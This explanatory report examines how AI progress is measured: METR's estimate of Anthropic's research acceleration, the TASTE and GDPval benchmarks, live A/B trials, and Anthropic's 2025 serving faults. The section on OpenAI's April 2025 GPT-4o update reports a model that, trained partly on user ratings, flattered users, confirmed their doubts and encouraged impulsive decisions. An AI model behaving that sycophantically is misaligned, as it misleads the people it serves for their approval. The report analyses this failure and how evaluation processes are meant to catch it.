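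METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data show. Controlled trials were the best check on self-reports, but they have become less reliable while the reported gains have grown. METR is now exploring other methods, such as using software to analyse coding agents' transcripts.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 used much richer evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own description, quoted by Mowshowitz, also lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement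 learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One member of the team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

The main published calculation uses Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the statistical interval, so the choice of method matters at least as much as chance.

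The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

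METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure. It thinks other factors also contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers told METR there are "signs of life".

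Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In Tadepalli's model, doubling both labour and research computing doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR is confident about training computation, but the objection still stands because experiments use separate runs. However, if Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it more useful, AI still indirectly caused the resulting progress, and the two estimates partly reflect different definitions of "due to AI".

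### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

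Readers therefore know that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but they can't examine its reasons. They also can't tell which stages of training sped up, or whether the redacted measures agree with the index. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

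METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight because it saw the evidence and published the conflict of interest, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability.

### A threshold set at two

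These estimates are relevant to the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing or other inputs.

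Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where its central estimate was just below two and it called exceeding two overall "plausible". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

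No available measure is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the result also depends on the comparison period. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compared recent progress with an average over an earlier period. If the fastest sustained rate was 10% above that average, METR's 1.9 would become 1.7.

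In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, read the published report as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company did not have to settle whether the current factor was slightly above or below two. This makes the threshold more useful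 as an early warning, because a clear measurement could take months. But the decision is hard for outsiders to check, because it rests on the company's own forecasts.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Most of these tests give the model a problem already chosen by someone else. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth months of work, and there is rarely a known right answer to check those decisions against. TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tries to measure this skill by showing a model two proposals for AI safety research and asking which is better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

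Luck can explain a fall from 60% to chance, but a month or two of progress can't. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is 5.2 points. A model that guessed every time would have about a 4% chance of matching at least 55 labels, or 60%. If five models all guessed, the chance that at least one would score that high is about 18%. The August result is therefore weak evidence that any model had learned to judge proposals, and the November results may show only that none has.

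By Wang's rule, one run of each version could reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more, which is most of the 17-point gap between the best model and the human estimate. A steady improvement of one or two points a month would go undetected for most of a year.

A score far enough below 50% would be more informative than one close to 50%. Guessing produces 36 matches (39%) or fewer only about 2% of the time. A model with such a score would be responding to real differences between the proposals but choosing the opposite of what the experts choose, so reversing its answers would make it a useful judge. For example, it might choose ambitious, detailed plans while the experts choose simple ones that a team could finish.

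The experts could also be wrong. Their labels record which proposal they preferred, which may not be the one that would lead to better research, and people's estimated agreement is only 77%. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models on general capability measures, so its result could mean that those measures don't capture research judgement or that TASTE measures it badly. Funding both proposals in each pair and comparing the results would help settle this, but the research could take a year or more, and by then the developers would have replaced every model in the test.

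## Evidence from expert judges, live trials and user reports

TASTE uses experts' preferences as an answer key, but experts can also judge a model's own work. If they compare it with work by a professional or an older version of the model, nobody has to write a correct answer in advance. Evaluators can then test models on slide decks, contracts and news articles, which have no single correct version. Users make similar judgements when they rate a reply or complain that a model has got worse.

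### Blind comparison on professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's best-known test of this kind, covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, it includes the 44 occupations with the highest total earnings that consist mainly of computer work, such as law and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. An expert takes about seven hours on average to complete a task.

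The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. An expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The main score is the share of comparisons in which experts rated the model's work as good as the professional's or better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%.

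The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

OpenAI's models improved fairly steadily at first, from 12.5% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 39.0% for GPT-5 (August 2025), or about 1.8 points a month. The nine verdicts on each task are not independent, so with 220 tasks the standard error can be as high as 3.4 points. If the difference between two versions has a similar error, the expected gain was twice that error only when the versions were nearly four months apart.

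Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a jump in scores on 11 December 2025. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 70% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-5, a gain of eight points a month.

Some of that gain may come from better presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues had already raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to convert its files to images and check them for errors. At the earlier rate, new models would have taken nearly three months to gain as much. Clients would value tidier slides, but this polish doesn't show that the model has become better at law or finance. OpenAI had also published the 220 requests and their reference files, so any developer could train on similar work.

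### How often experts agree

Two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Cases where only one of them called it a tie counted as half an agreement.

To see what this does to a score, ignore ties and suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better. If each expert independently picks it with probability *q*, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

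*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.708

This gives a *q* of about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. But if the score averages individual verdicts, a model that is better on a share *w* of the tasks will score

0.82*w* + 0.18(1 − *w*) = 0.18 + 0.64*w*

A real improvement of ten points would appear as about six points, and a model whose work was always better than the professional's would score only 82%.

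Experts agree more when the difference is obvious, so that ceiling is not fixed. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement should fall as models approach the experts' level and rise again if they go far beyond it. The score is therefore least sensitive when models are about as good as the experts, as OpenAI's were in late 2025.

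### Is GDPval near its ceiling?

The paper describes the test as having no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the professionals' work with a stronger model's. This matters more as win rates against people approach 100%. Suppose an old version beats the experts on 90% of tasks and a new one on 95%, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1. If the odds combine in the simplest way, the new version should beat the old one 19 times for every 9 losses, or 68% of the time, when experts compare the two directly. That is 18 points above an even split, while the gain against people is only five points.

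OpenAI may already have moved on to other tests. By late October 2026 it had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article (2026) on the model's ARC-AGI-3 results. On its launch page, OpenAI instead promotes computer-use tests, including OSWorld 2.0, on which Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. The missing result doesn't prove that GDPval had saturated, since OpenAI may have skipped it because expert grading is slow and expensive.

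Artificial Analysis runs the GDPval tasks separately and gives each model a rating. It listed GPT-5.5 first on 29 April 2026 with 1777, and Claude Opus 4.8 first by 3 June with 1890. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 113 points means winning about 66% of comparisons. *GDPval Leaderboard* (2025), an unofficial compilation, gives the leading models' ratings in December 2025 with intervals of roughly 50 points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such ratings has an interval of about 70 points either way, so the 113-point rise would be larger than the error. The rise would still mean little if the company refitted the scale between the two dates.

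Neither kind of score reflects how efficiently a model works. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its maximum effort, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. An expert who sees only the finished report can't give a model credit for taking fewer turns.

### When a model replaces the judges

An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. At that rate, 1,980 comparisons cost roughly $170,000 for each model version. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

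The grader is further behind a second expert in accuracy than the five-point difference in agreement suggests. If an expert picks the better work 82% of the time, an agreement of 65.7% implies that the grader picks it only about 74% of the time. Errors by different experts also tend to cancel out when three of them vote, whereas a single model may repeat the same mistake every time it grades the same document.

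The grader's mistakes also favour some models. It agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models rate their own answers above others'. In a month-to-month comparison, a new version could score higher just because it resembles the grader more closely than the old one did. Replacing the grader with a newer model would be just as bad, because scores from before and after the change would follow different standards.

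Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. It can't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that need the internet or a programming language other than Python. A developer could use the grader to screen many checkpoints, then pay experts to compare the best two or three.

### From a win rate to useful work

A customer still has to check the model's work, which takes away most of the apparent saving. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. If someone spends 109 minutes reviewing its attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is worse than their own would be, the average time is

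4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-5.2's win rate of 70% and the same review time, it would be about 1.7 times as fast. At the earlier rate of progress, another month of development would have saved about seven minutes per task.

This leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it, or nearly 2% of all its work, as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. A new version could win more comparisons and still be a worse choice if its rare failures were more damaging.

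The tasks are also tidier than most office work. When the team cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval to track how well models do economically valuable work. This version gives a model one attempt, with no chance to ask a question or respond to feedback, though OpenAI planned more interactive versions. Yann Dubois, who works on training at the company, discussed the wider move from checkable problems to realistic tests of usefulness in a May 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*.

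Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP. They test fields such as chip design and biology, where they expect AI to earn the most money first, and the best model scores 12%. Their tasks are better for separating frontier models, while GDPval is better for finding out whether progress reaches ordinary professions.

### How a live trial works

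In a live trial, or A/B test, a developer gives the new version to randomly chosen users and leaves the rest on the old one. The two groups should therefore bring similar tasks and expectations. People in a live trial are mostly doing their own work, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters know they are comparing models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company runs small trials after a new version passes its safety checks. In these trials, the company records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

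Live trials can be so large that chance error is rarely the problem, even over a single month. If users prefer the new version's reply 51% of the time, a developer needs about 19,600 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard sample-size formula. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one user in 10,000 would provide more than enough.

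User approval can rise while quality falls. Suppose the user is wrong about something in a tenth of conversations. The old version corrects them and 40% approve, while the new version agrees with them and 80% approve. In all other conversations the two versions are equally good and 60% approve of either. Overall approval rises from 58% to 62%, although the new version misleads people in one conversation out of ten. A larger trial would only make the developer more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the new version is better.

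Usage data are also ambiguous. People may send more messages because the model is more useful, or because they have to keep clarifying what they meant. Newsroom America reports OpenAI research that found weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, or about 20% a month. The research linked benchmark gains to faster growth in use. But it was not a randomized trial, and companies were also learning to use the models and giving more of their staff's work to agents.

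### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a live trial involved an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which include mathematics, coding and conversation. The small group of users in the live trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and they did not mention sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of helping them. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company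 released the update because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' doubts.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

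OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies. The company also used such ratings to judge the live trial. Because it had trained the model partly on the same measure, the trial was poor evidence that the update was better. An independent check would have measured something that training had not rewarded, such as whether experts thought the advice was good.

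OpenAI changed its process in several ways:

- It added tests for sycophancy to the checks before a release.
- It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the live trial looks good.
- It gave more weight to hands-on testing by its staff.
- It planned an optional early phase in which volunteers try some versions and comment on them.
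- It promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Giving testers' judgments more weight seems right, but one case isn't enough to show how much more. We know about these testers' doubts because the release went wrong. If testers have doubts about half of all updates, and most of those updates turn out fine, a developer that always acted on the doubts would block many good versions. OpenAI could check how well testers predict problems by asking them to record a verdict before every release and comparing it with the outcome.

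It also helps if testers say exactly what is wrong. In METR's trial, software developers misjudged how much AI sped them up, so a tester's sense that a version is 10% better is weak evidence. A report that the model praised a terrible business plan is more useful, because the model's developer can try to reproduce it.

### Three faults at Anthropic

User complaints revealed a different kind of decline a few months later. In September 2025 Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

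| Fault | Started | Main fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers disrupted token generation | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code |
| New code triggered a hidden bug in the software that selects likely tokens | 25–26 August | 4 September, with a further fix on the 12th | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices |

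The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misdirected. Once one request had gone to the wrong server, the same person's later requests were likely to go there too, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

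Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy. If a misdirected request were 10 percentage points more likely to fail, the average score would have fallen by only 1.6 points at the peak, when 16% of requests were misdirected. That is less than the standard error of one run on SWE-bench Verified at a score of 50%. At the original rate of 0.8%, the score would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point.

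User complaints were also slow to reveal the faults. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. If misdirected users were three times as likely to complain as others, total complaints would have risen by 1.6% at first and by 32% at the peak. Only the second increase would stand out from normal daily variation. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

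Since then, Anthropic has written evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and has said it will run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the case as resolved on 17 September.

### A changed model or a changed service

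Faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude worse without changing the trained model. OpenAI's new system prompt changed GPT-4o's behaviour on Sunday night, before the company replaced the model. In both cases, users saw the same product name throughout.

A developer can separate the two causes fairly easily by comparing a live server with a reference copy of the model. If the model is the same, both should produce nearly the same list of likely next tokens for the same text. The comparison needs no answer key, and a page of text gives hundreds of tokens to compare. It would catch a missing token far sooner than a coding benchmark.

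Outsiders usually can't see those lists. They can send a model the same questions every day, and if its score drops by much more than chance would explain, they know something has changed. But they can't tell whether the developer updated the model, changed its instructions or broke a server unless the developer says so. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, and its account of the faults is consistent with that, but customers can't independently check this.

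Complaints may also increase when the model hasn't changed. After a few weeks with a new version, people may give it harder work and notice more of its failures. The next version may then seem like a large improvement simply because expectations have fallen. Heavy users, who are often programmers, also send more reports than occasional users. Complaints are therefore useful for finding sudden faults but nearly useless for measuring a month of ordinary progress, since few people write in to report a slight improvement.

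### Comparing several months of trials

A randomized trial run within one month avoids the problem of changing expectations, because both groups have the same expectations. Comparing trials from different months is harder. Suppose a developer releases a version every month and users prefer each one to its predecessor 52% of the time. The odds that a user prefers the newer version are 52/48, or 1.083. After six releases, the odds of preferring the newest version to the original should be 1.083⁶, or about 1.62, which means users should prefer it 62% of the time.

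That calculation assumes that monthly preferences add up to a matching preference over the whole period. Users might prefer each version to the last because it is slightly warmer, yet dislike the sixth. Small biases also accumulate. If half of each month's two-point lead came from a more agreeable tone, the true figure after six months would be 56%.

The developer can check by keeping a small, random group of users on the original version for all six months and comparing that version directly with the newest. Experts could compare the two versions' work on the same tasks at the end. Keeping the old model running costs money, and the users who stay on it get a worse product.
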